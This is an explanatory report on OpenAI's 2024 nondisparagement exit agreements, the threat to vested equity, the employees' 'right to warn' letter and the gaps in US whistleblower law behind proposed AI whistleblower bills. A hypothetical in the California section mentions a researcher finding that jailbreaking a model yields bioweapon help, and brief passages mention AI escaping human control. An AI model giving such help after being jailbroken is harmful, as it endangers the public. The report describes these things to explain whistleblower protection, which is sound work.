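# How OpenAI's 2024 nondisclosure controversy led to federal AI whistleblower bills

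## Employment contracts, silence and whistleblower law before 2024

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress that would forbid employers to punish people who report certain dangers or violations of law in artificial intelligence. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025. A year earlier, the press had revealed that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, by the legal researchers Bullock and Arnold (2025), treats the bill as the culmination of that controversy. Whether that is right depends partly on what protection workers already had in early 2024, before OpenAI's exit agreements became public.

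A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, most often their own employer. In the United States, contract law governs any promise they made to keep quiet, and whistleblower law governs whether the employer may punish them for speaking.

### What employees sign

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from revealing specified information. An employment NDA covers the employer's confidential information, such as source code, unreleased products, customer lists or, at an AI company, model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the system work. New employees commonly sign one with their hiring paperwork. An ordinary NDA generally does not stop them from discussing information that has become public.

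A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism of the other party, even criticism based on public facts. Suppose a former engineer reads in a newspaper that her old company has cut its safety testing, and she writes online that the decision was reckless. Her post would break a nondisparagement clause if she had signed one, but not an NDA, because she revealed no secret.

Technology companies pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. Employees earn it in instalments over several years, and the part already earned is called vested equity. Someone who resigns normally gives up the unvested part and keeps the rest.

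An employer may also ask a departing employee to sign a general release, a document in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as a claim for discrimination or wrongful dismissal. Because a contract generally binds only if each side gives something, the employer usually offers severance pay that it did not otherwise owe. The same document may include a nondisparagement clause. Under this ordinary arrangement, an employee who refuses to sign loses the severance but keeps whatever they had already earned.

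American law gives great weight to freedom of contract. Competent adults may sign away most rights unless the contract violates an important public policy, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an earlier guide from the legal research institute LawAI that Bullock and Arnold's article builds on. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower for this reason. But few employees can tell in advance whether a court would protect them, and the prospect of a lawsuit deters people even when the employer would lose. LawAI points out that a company may adopt a very broad NDA just to be safe, without wanting to silence anyone.

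Trade secret law also restricts what employees can disclose, even if they have signed nothing. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Someone who wrongfully discloses one can be sued or even criminally charged. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

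### A separate law for each industry

In almost every state, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower statutes define certain reports as protected disclosures and prohibit employers from retaliating against the people who make them. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats and other harm done because of the report.

No single federal statute did this for private-sector workers in early 2024. Congress had instead legislated industry by industry. OSHA, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, enforces more than 20 such laws, which its *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) covers. Six of them show the range.

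| Law | Whose workers | Reports it protects | Days to file a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Private employers generally | Hazards to safety and health at work | 30 |
| Energy Reorganization Act | Nuclear licensees and contractors | Violations of nuclear safety law | 180 |
| AIR21 | Airlines, aircraft makers, their suppliers | Violations of aviation safety law | 90 |
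| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Public companies and their contractors | Mail, wire, bank, securities and shareholder fraud; breaches of securities rules | 180 |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railroads and contractors | Violations of rail safety law, and hazardous conditions | 180 |
| MAP-21 | Vehicle makers, part suppliers, dealers | Violations of vehicle safety law, and defects | 180 |

The laws also differ in how strongly they protect workers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a worker must show that the punishment would not have happened but for the report, and has no right to sue on their own behalf. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the worker need only show that the report contributed to the punishment, and may go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided the case within 180 days. Sarbanes-Oxley also has a waiver ban, under which whistleblower rights "may not be waived by any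 agreement, policy form, or condition of employment".

Most of these laws were responses to earlier problems in the industries they cover. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* dates the nuclear protections to 1978 and the aviation ones to 2000. Sarbanes-Oxley followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis. Dodd-Frank protects and pays people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment and corporate disclosure. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, made under the Act, forbids companies from impeding such reports, including by contract.

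Congress was still adding to the list in these years. The Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide* (2016) does not cover money laundering or criminal antitrust, while the 2024 chart covers both. Neither has an entry for AI or technology companies. But in April 2024, a month before the OpenAI story broke, *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (Bloch-Wehba, 2024) described how insiders at technology firms had already prompted congressional hearings and new bills on subjects from cybersecurity to free speech.

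There is some disagreement about how well federal law protected private-sector whistleblowers. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises congressional staff on whistleblowers, counts most private-sector workers as covered by at least one sector law. LawAI says that, by default, no federal statute protects them. The two descriptions are compatible because protection depends on what the worker reports. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects a programmer who complains about blocked fire exits, but the same programmer may have no protection when raising concerns about what the company's software will do to strangers.

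### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

Federal employees had broader protection under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which covered disclosures of illegal conduct, gross mismanagement, gross waste or substantial dangers to health and safety. The law worked badly at first. Senator Carl Levin, who sponsored its successor, cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which about 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. Between the two surveys, the share who kept silent for fear of reprisal rose from 20 to 37 percent. Congress responded with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

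The Act protects a disclosure that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. A federal employee can therefore warn of a danger without naming any law that someone has broken. The belief must be one that a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach. Disagreement over policy alone does not qualify.

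The board that hears these cases considers how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how serious it would be. A federal appeals court has explained that likelihood and timing help determine whether a danger is specific, while severity helps determine whether it is substantial. Someone who warned that a particular AI model, due for release next month, gives working instructions for a pathogen would have a fair claim under this test. A warning that AI in general may one day escape human control would probably fail on likelihood and timing, however severe the harm.

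The Act is also unusually broad in other ways. Employees may take the information to anyone, including newspapers, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. Courts have applied the Act to a former chief of the US Park Police who spoke to the *Washington Post*. Since 2012, the law has barred agencies from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement on their staff unless it states that their whistleblower rights still apply.

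The Act covers most civil servants in the executive branch, but not those at the FBI or the intelligence agencies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it covers only government employees. That is true of the Act but slightly understates the reach of the standard, because separate laws give the same protection to employees of federal contractors and grantees, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Some staff at an AI company with a government contract might therefore have been able to invoke the standard, but nobody had written it into a law specifically for the AI industry.

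### California's general rule

Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI models have their headquarters in California, so the most important state law for their staff is the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024). It covers workers in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and may not adopt a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents such reports. An employer who violates the section owes the employee up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies, and a court may also award attorney's fees.

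All of this applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. The section also lets employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and it does not mention individual contracts. California later reused the section's "rule, regulation, or policy" wording in an AI bill, and LawAI doubts that this wording would cover an individually negotiated NDA.

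Most other states also protected only reports of violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, and Illinois has since adopted the "substantial and specific danger" wording for all employees.

### A warning about a lawful product

Suppose that in early 2024 a researcher at a privately owned AI company in San Francisco is testing a new model. She finds that jailbreaking the model, or bypassing its safeguards, lets a user get very effective help in making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. It has not lied about the tests, and no law forbids the release. She reports the danger to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

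The Occupational Safety and Health Act does not protect the employee, because the hazard is to the public and not to people at work. The nuclear and aviation laws do not cover her industry. Sarbanes-Oxley covers a private company only where it works as a contractor for a public one, and she is reporting a danger, not a fraud. If she moved to Google, whose parent company is publicly traded, the law would cover her employer, but she would still not be reporting fraud. Dodd-Frank also requires a securities violation. She might have had one to report if the company had told investors that the model was safe, but it did not.

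The Whistleblower Protection Act would have protected the employee's report if she had run the same tests as a civil servant in a government laboratory, but it does not cover private-sector employees. California's section does cover them, but it does not protect her report because she cannot point to a violation. Her remaining option is the judge-made rule against dismissals that offend a clearly established public policy. LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help, it is hard to predict whether that rule will apply.

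She has lost her job, and the company could also sue her for breach of her NDA. If her report contained trade secrets, the 2016 immunity does not cover it, because she was not reporting a suspected violation of law. A railroad worker who reported a hazardous condition on the line would have been far better protected, even if the condition broke no regulation.

A determined lawyer might still find some violation to plead, because federal criminal law is broad and the California section requires only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred. Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar case about cyberattacks, in which the company does misstate its test results. They concede that a prosecutor might succeed after a disaster, but they doubt that the employee would have any recourse if the company fired her. Their doubt seems right, and someone deciding whether to risk her career needs to know beforehand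 whether she is protected.

Legislators had some reason to tie protection to lawbreaking. A court can judge whether a law was broken more easily than whether something is dangerous, which colleagues can dispute in good faith. A law that protected every disclosure about advanced models would also let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring one person with access to them, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. LawAI takes these objections seriously and suggests limiting protection, if necessary, to reports made to a designated government office. The researcher in the example had gone only to the government, so the objections barely apply to her case.

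### How a bill moves through Congress

A state can close the gap only for its own workers, so closing it nationwide requires Congress. Any senator or representative may introduce a bill in their own chamber, and colleagues may join as cosponsors. The chamber refers the bill to the committee responsible for the subject, which may hold hearings, amend it, send it on for a vote or take no action. Most bills stay in committee and lapse when the two-year Congress ends. The House and the Senate must pass identical wording before a bill can go to the president, so supporters often have a member of the other chamber introduce a matching text, called a companion bill.

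## May 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

The public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). Piper had seen the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Anyone who signed promised not to criticise the company for the rest of their life, and would break the agreement by telling someone that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, so OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned, rather than severance pay, in exchange for signing.

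### How the arrangement worked

Over the following week, Piper used contracts, letters and emails that former employees gave her to work out how OpenAI could threaten their vested equity. The process began with the pay OpenAI offered new staff, which combined a salary with profit participation units (PPUs), or claims on the company's future profits. OpenAI issued PPUs instead of ordinary stock because it was then a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. For many employees, the PPUs were worth more than the salary.

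Under the paperwork that came with the offer, an employee had to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their units. This applied to vested units, because a separate clause already returned unvested ones to the company, as is normal. Nobody Piper interviewed had thought much about the condition when they joined. They had little reason to, since most people who leave a job have no legal claims they want to bring.

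The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity repeated the 60-day condition. They also let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and decide who could take part in sales of units.

Control over sales mattered a great deal because OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell PPUs on the stock market the way Google employees can sell vested shares. They could sell only in a tender offer, which the company arranges so that investors can buy equity from employees. A tender offer in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Someone whom OpenAI excluded from every tender offer would own units worth perhaps millions on paper but have no way to sell them.

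When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter reminding them that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The enclosed release covered far more than legal claims. The table gives its main terms in their usual sense.

| Term | What the departing employee gave up |
|---|---|
| Release of claims | Suing OpenAI over anything that happened during the job |
| Nondisparagement | Criticising OpenAI, with no end date |
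| Confidentiality | Revealing the company's information, or the existence of the agreement |
| Arbitration | Taking a dispute to open court instead of a private arbitrator |
| Nonsolicitation | Recruiting former colleagues away from OpenAI |
| Noninterference | Disrupting OpenAI's business relationships, in broad wording |

In return, the employee kept the vested units and got nothing else.

The deadline could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week so that a lawyer could read them, a company representative answered that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was only "doing things by the book", although the contract gave the employee 60 days.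 Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Business Insider quoted from Piper's reporting, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead wrote that without a signed release he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat had a better legal basis than the first, because the incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over tender offers. The company could also carry it out and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

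OpenAI may not have treated every departing employee this way. Cullen O'Keefe, who left to become research director at LawAI, wrote in May 2024 that he had no nondisparagement obligations to the company. At least one other former employee said OpenAI had never offered him such an agreement.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, according to a profile in TIME, and resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit papers.

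He wrote online at the time that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future, that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a little. He did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. By refusing, he kept the right to give his opinion but not to reveal secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

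Reports differ on how much money Kokotajlo put at risk. A *New York Times* article carried by the NZ Herald gives his own figure of roughly US$1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME puts it at about $2 million. He had earlier written that the units were hard to value but probably made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Estimates naturally vary because the units have no market price between tender offers. Together, the 85 percent and $1.7 million figures imply family wealth of about $2 million, so by any of these estimates he was risking most of it.

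Piper's first report said Kokotajlo had to surrender his vested equity, while OpenAI insisted that it had never cancelled anyone's. The 60-day condition probably explains the difference. Kokotajlo left in April, so the period had not yet run out in mid-May, and OpenAI had not yet had occasion to cancel the equity he had accepted losing. Within days, the company promised never to cancel it.

People who had signed the agreement could not acknowledge that it existed. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to do so, though he may not have planned this. He was the only former employee Piper named in her first report as having confirmed the choice OpenAI gave departing employees. Commentators soon called him the first person to refuse. That may be true, but outsiders could not check because the agreements were secret.

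### From the first report to the release

On Monday 13 May, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Over the next few days, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had jointly led the superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI systems much more capable than people. In his announcement, Leike wrote only "I resigned". Other safety researchers had left in the preceding months with almost as little explanation, and people outside the company were guessing why.

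Piper published her report on Friday 17 May, before OpenAI had replied to her questions. A spokesperson later told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources close to OpenAI regarded this as a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

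On Saturday, chief executive Sam Altman confirmed on X that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote that the company had never used it. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he added (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He wrote that the team had already spent about a month correcting the paperwork, and invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him. This put the burden on people who had promised silence, and who still held units that OpenAI controlled, to approach him individually.

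On Wednesday 22 May, Altman answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, together with Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. The same day, Piper published her second report, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and showed who had signed them. OpenAI responded that evening with a fuller statement, saying it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also apologised for not changing the language sooner.

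OpenAI sent the message to former employees on Thursday 23 May, six days after the first report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message's main promise, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed the agreement.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Altman's statement did not explain how the provision could have reached every departing employee without the chief executive knowing. Kwon told employees that it had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

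The leaked papers made the explanation harder to accept. Business Insider pointed to the holding company's incorporation documents, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. All three signatures were his. The letters telling leavers to sign or lose their units carried the names of Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president for people. Lightcap had signed the release. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know.

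Altman's signature is weaker evidence than that, because chief executives often sign long documents prepared by lawyers without reading each clause. He may not have known what the release contained or how staff were using it. Kwon and Lightcap are in a more difficult position, because the letter with Kwon's name on it stated the condition in one plain sentence, and Lightcap's document was the agreement that imposed the silence.

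Terms that take back vested equity are rare in Silicon Valley, and lawyers do not normally add such unusual terms to a contract unless the client wants them, which also counts against the company's account. Critics also asked why Altman would have thought that one departing employee after another was giving up the right to criticise OpenAI without getting anything in return. Others argued in Altman's defence that an intelligent executive would never have created a scheme so certain to cause a scandal once it became public, though the agreements forbade people to mention them and the scheme stayed hidden for about five years.

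The timing is awkward too. If the team caught the problem about a month before Altman's apology, that was around mid to late April. Piper obtained exit papers dated 29 April 2024 and signed by Lightcap that still contained the terms. A company can stop telling people that they will lose their equity much faster than it can redraft a contract, which might take some weeks.

OpenAI did not directly answer Piper's question about how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. From the evidence of May 2024, it is reasonable to conclude that several senior executives had put their names to the arrangement and that Altman had every opportunity to learn of it, but the documents do not establish that he had read the clause. Some readers were less inclined to believe him because OpenAI's board had briefly removed him six months earlier for not being "consistently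 candid" with it.

### Whom the release covered

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of its former employees from their promises not to disparage the company. The others had mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. The exception made commercial sense, because releasing only the former employee would leave OpenAI bound by its own promise, and releasing both sides would remove a protection the employee might want.

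The exception could still matter even if it covered few people. A departing executive with a good lawyer might obtain a promise in return for signing, which a junior engineer with seven days to sign usually would not. The people most likely to have mutual agreements were therefore senior ones, who had probably seen most of what went on at the top of the company. Outsiders could not tell who they were, so they could not know whether a former employee who stayed quiet after 23 May was still bound by an agreement or simply had nothing to say.

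Because of this uncertainty, some people suggested that everyone in the field should publish a dated statement that they had not signed any agreement whose existence they had to keep secret. Anyone who later signed such an agreement would take the statement down. Internet companies had used the same device, known as a warrant canary, to hint that they had received secret government orders. Several people posted such statements in the following weeks.

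Sceptics also doubted whether the message legally bound OpenAI. The company had announced what it would do but had not signed new contracts with former employees, who had given nothing in exchange. A court could well have enforced the promise anyway, because the law sometimes protects people who reasonably rely on a promise, and anyone who criticised OpenAI after receiving the message would have relied on it heavily. But former employees would again have had to go to court to find out.

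The message contained no promise about tender offers. When Piper asked whether OpenAI would use its power to exclude people who refused to sign, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The reply did not mention people who refused to sign. Its claim about past sales is also doubtful. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI had drawn criticism because earlier sales penalised former staff who had joined competitors.

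The company changed these rules in June 2024 and told staff that current and former employees would take part equally in its annual tender offers. In the next big sale, that December, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity. Goldman reports that about 400 current and former employees were eligible, and each could sell up to $10 million. The treatment was not quite equal, because if people offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first and former ones could count on selling only $2 million. But former employees were included, and even the founders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI in 2021 to start a rival, appeared to qualify. Permanent exclusion was now a much weaker threat to someone with a stake the size of Kokotajlo's.

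### Could OpenAI have enforced the agreements?

OpenAI dropped the clauses before any court had ruled on them. Lawyers and former employees had already begun to argue that the clauses were void under basic rules of contract.

One ground was a lack of consideration, the legal term for what each side must give under a contract. An employer can often change the terms of a job partway through because the worker gets continued employment in return and is free to quit. A departing worker gets no further employment, and OpenAI's exit agreement offered only vested units, which the employee had already earned. On this view, OpenAI gave nothing in return for the promise of silence, so the promise was not binding.

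OpenAI could reasonably have replied that the duty to sign a release was in the original paperwork, and that employees accepted it on joining in exchange for their units. On this argument, the units came with that condition from the start, so the company did not need to offer anything new when an employee left. The argument is stronger because PPUs are not ordinary shares. A shareholder owns property that the law recognises independently, while a PPU holder has a contractual claim on profits, whose value depends on the terms of the contract.

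But the original paperwork required only a "general release". If that phrase has its usual meaning, employees had agreed to give up their legal claims but not to a lifetime ban on criticism. Courts are reluctant to read a contract as letting one party demand whatever it likes. That weakens any argument that OpenAI was entitled to decide what the release contained, because the company could then have added any demand, and employees would have kept their vested units only for as long as it chose. If only a standard release was required, a departing employee could have had a lawyer draft one, signed it within the 60 days, and kept both the units and the right to speak.

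This seems the stronger of the two arguments, but it depends on the exact wording. A contract may define its own terms, and a court will usually presume that people have read what they signed, so a broad definition of "general release" somewhere in the equity documents could have saved OpenAI's position. The company could also have easily supplied the missing consideration, since the law does not require the two sides to exchange things of equal value. A promise not to disparage the employee would probably have been enough. The mutual agreements, which OpenAI kept in force, were therefore also the ones a court was most likely to uphold.

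One lawyer who drafts employment agreements defended much of the practice as standard and thought that anyone who signed without legal advice had only themselves to blame. But the lawyer objected to treating a release of claims as a promise never to criticise the company, and thought the seven-day limit was highly unusual, since three weeks would have been closer to normal.

Labour law offered another way to challenge the agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered laid-off staff severance agreements with confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The law firm WSGR explains that under the ruling, *McLaren Macomb*, an employer breaks the law merely by offering terms that restrict employees' rights under the National Labor Relations Act. OpenAI's exit agreements look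 similar. But those rights concern pay and working conditions, and the Act does not cover supervisors, so the Act would have helped an engineer who wanted to discuss her hours or equity more than one who wanted to warn that a model was dangerous.

California also restricts separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful conduct at work. A former employee would have found this restriction hard to use for the same reason as the state's whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations. Kokotajlo's complaint was that OpenAI would not behave responsibly with a future technology, and no statute made that illegal. In July 2024, whistleblowers argued that the agreements also broke securities rules.

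Together, these arguments gave a former employee a good chance of defeating the ban on criticism. They were weaker against the threat to withhold access to tender offers, because OpenAI could point to terms that expressly gave it discretion and could act without going to court.

### Why people signed anyway

An employee who was confident that the agreement was void could still sensibly decide to sign it. For example, someone with $2 million in vested units might believe that OpenAI had only a one in ten chance of enforcing its threat. Refusing to sign would then cost her an expected $200,000 before legal fees, while signing would cost her nothing that day. In return for refusing, she would get the freedom to make criticisms that she may never want to make, and most of the benefit of any useful criticism would go to the public.

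She also had to decide with very little information. With a week to answer, she might not find a lawyer who understood PPUs. Former colleagues who had signed could not tell her what they had done. If she fought the company and won, the arbitration clause might keep the result private, and the next person to leave would not know about it.

The pressure continued after signing. OpenAI could cancel the units of someone who signed and later broke the agreement, and a former employee had to wait for the company's next tender offer to sell. Until then, OpenAI had control over its critics' money. An employer that wants to punish a former worker normally has to sue and prove its case, but OpenAI could simply not act, and the former employee would have to sue.

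The agreements do not explain all of the silence. On the day of Piper's first report, before OpenAI changed its exit papers, Leike said publicly that he thought the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. After the release of 23 May, people who followed the company noticed that few former employees came forward, including some who had worked on policy and on testing models. Some of those who stayed silent may have had mutual agreements. Others may have disliked publicity, wanted to keep friends at OpenAI, or had no complaint.

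The release freed some former employees to give their opinions of OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned on 14 May, criticised the company publicly once the new policy was in place, writing that its failures to take responsibility went well beyond the superalignment team. She and the others still could not reveal what they had learned at work, because the release did not change the confidentiality agreements they had signed when they joined.

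## June 2024: the employees' "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released most of its former employees from their promises not to criticise it, some of them published an open letter about the confidentiality agreements that still bound them. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they asked AI companies to let staff warn outsiders about risks, including, as a last resort, by making confidential information public.

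Thirteen current and former employees signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Seven gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind. The other six were all from OpenAI and stayed anonymous, including all four signers who still worked there. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times*, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that they feared retaliation.

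Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo and Ziegler had organised the group, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders at AI companies. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, approached Kokotajlo after Piper's first report and represented the group without charge.

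The signers were a small share of the people who had worked at OpenAI, and neither Sutskever nor Leike signed. The signers had different reasons for signing. Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at any employer, and that he signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. *OpenAI #8* (2024), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Nanda's post and several others from that week.

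### The signers' argument

The signers pointed out that AI companies have information outsiders lack about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. The signers did not expect every company to share it voluntarily, because companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

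They added that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board, for example, was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors left.

The signers argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company, which might itself be the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Some of the signers also feared retaliation.

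Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published set of procedures for testing its models for dangerous abilities, which he considered thorough. If the company gave the testing team too little time before a launch, it would break its own commitment but perhaps no law. A team member who noticed could report it only to the company.

Most of these premises are accurate, although Rule 21F-17 already prohibited using confidentiality agreements to block reports to the SEC. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's exit release and later founded METR, a group that evaluates AI models, put confidentiality agreements first among the forces that discouraged criticism of AI companies, because they cover anything a person observed inside a company. She also named informal pressure, such as a laboratory becoming less keen to collaborate, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts, neither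 of which new contracts would remove.

The letter's claim that employees are among the few who can hold companies to account is easier to dispute, because outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale and journalists can report what it does. But neither can easily find out whether a company skipped a test before launch or overruled its own safety staff.

### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders uses examples from an imaginary company to explain what kind of information each principle covers.

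Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The word "hindering" matters because OpenAI had promised never to cancel vested units but, Saunders complained, had still not said whether it would keep critics out of tender offers. The principle covers only criticism about risk, so it would not protect a former employee who called her old manager a bully. Saunders quotes a broader wording without this limit, possibly from an earlier draft.

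Under the second principle, a company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to report concerns privately to its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff should be able to check that the company cannot identify them. Saunders wants each report to reach all the recipients at once, so that no single recipient can suppress it. His example of a bad system is a telephone line to a single director who can tell who is calling. The independent organisation would keep the company's secrets, but it could announce that it had received several reports about an issue and thought the company was acting irresponsibly.

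The third principle would also let staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property were "appropriately protected". Saunders distinguishes these from confidential information, although an employment NDA usually treats them alike. He defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a company's systems work that would help another organisation copy them and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is anything that is not public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive edge. Suppose that managers say openly in meetings that they do not care whether their AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside would break her NDA, but the third principle would protect her because a competitor would learn nothing about how to build the system.

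Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. The signers accepted that staff should reveal no more than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. If none exists, staff would remain free to go public. In Saunders's example, an employee named Eve reports a concern through the company's anonymous process and is promised an answer within 30 days. She hears nothing, so she talks to a reporter and keeps the confidential details to a minimum. The principle would not have protected her if she had ignored the process and posted an angry thread containing intellectual property.

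| Principle | Information covered | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on criticism | Opinions and public facts | Anyone |
| 2. Anonymous reporting | Confidential information about the concern, including trade secrets | Board, regulators, independent organisation |
| 3. Open criticism | Confidential information about the concern, except trade secrets | The same recipients, and the public |
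| 4. Last resort | All confidential information about the concern | The public, after other processes fail or where none exists |

### Asking for promises instead of a law

The letter did not call for a statute. VentureBeat described its principles as ones the signers wanted companies to accept voluntarily, and Saunders calls them "principles, not laws". Relying on voluntary commitments is in tension with the letter's argument that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, because those would also be reasons to refuse the commitments, or to make them and later drop them.

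Saunders answers that the principles show where laws and company policies should go, and that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company is broadly following them. Kokotajlo and his group also told the *New York Times* that they wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry. The group could make a public request to companies in a few weeks, long before Congress could pass a law, and a refusal would also be informative.

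Some companies did act on the first principle. Anthropic had used similar nondisparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, but in July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The removals began three days before the letter appeared, so the reporting on OpenAI is a likelier cause than the letter.

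### Few specific allegations

Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) that the signers offered little detail. He found one specific complaint in the *New York Times* article. Kokotajlo had said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did this without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He said the board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop the wider release. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

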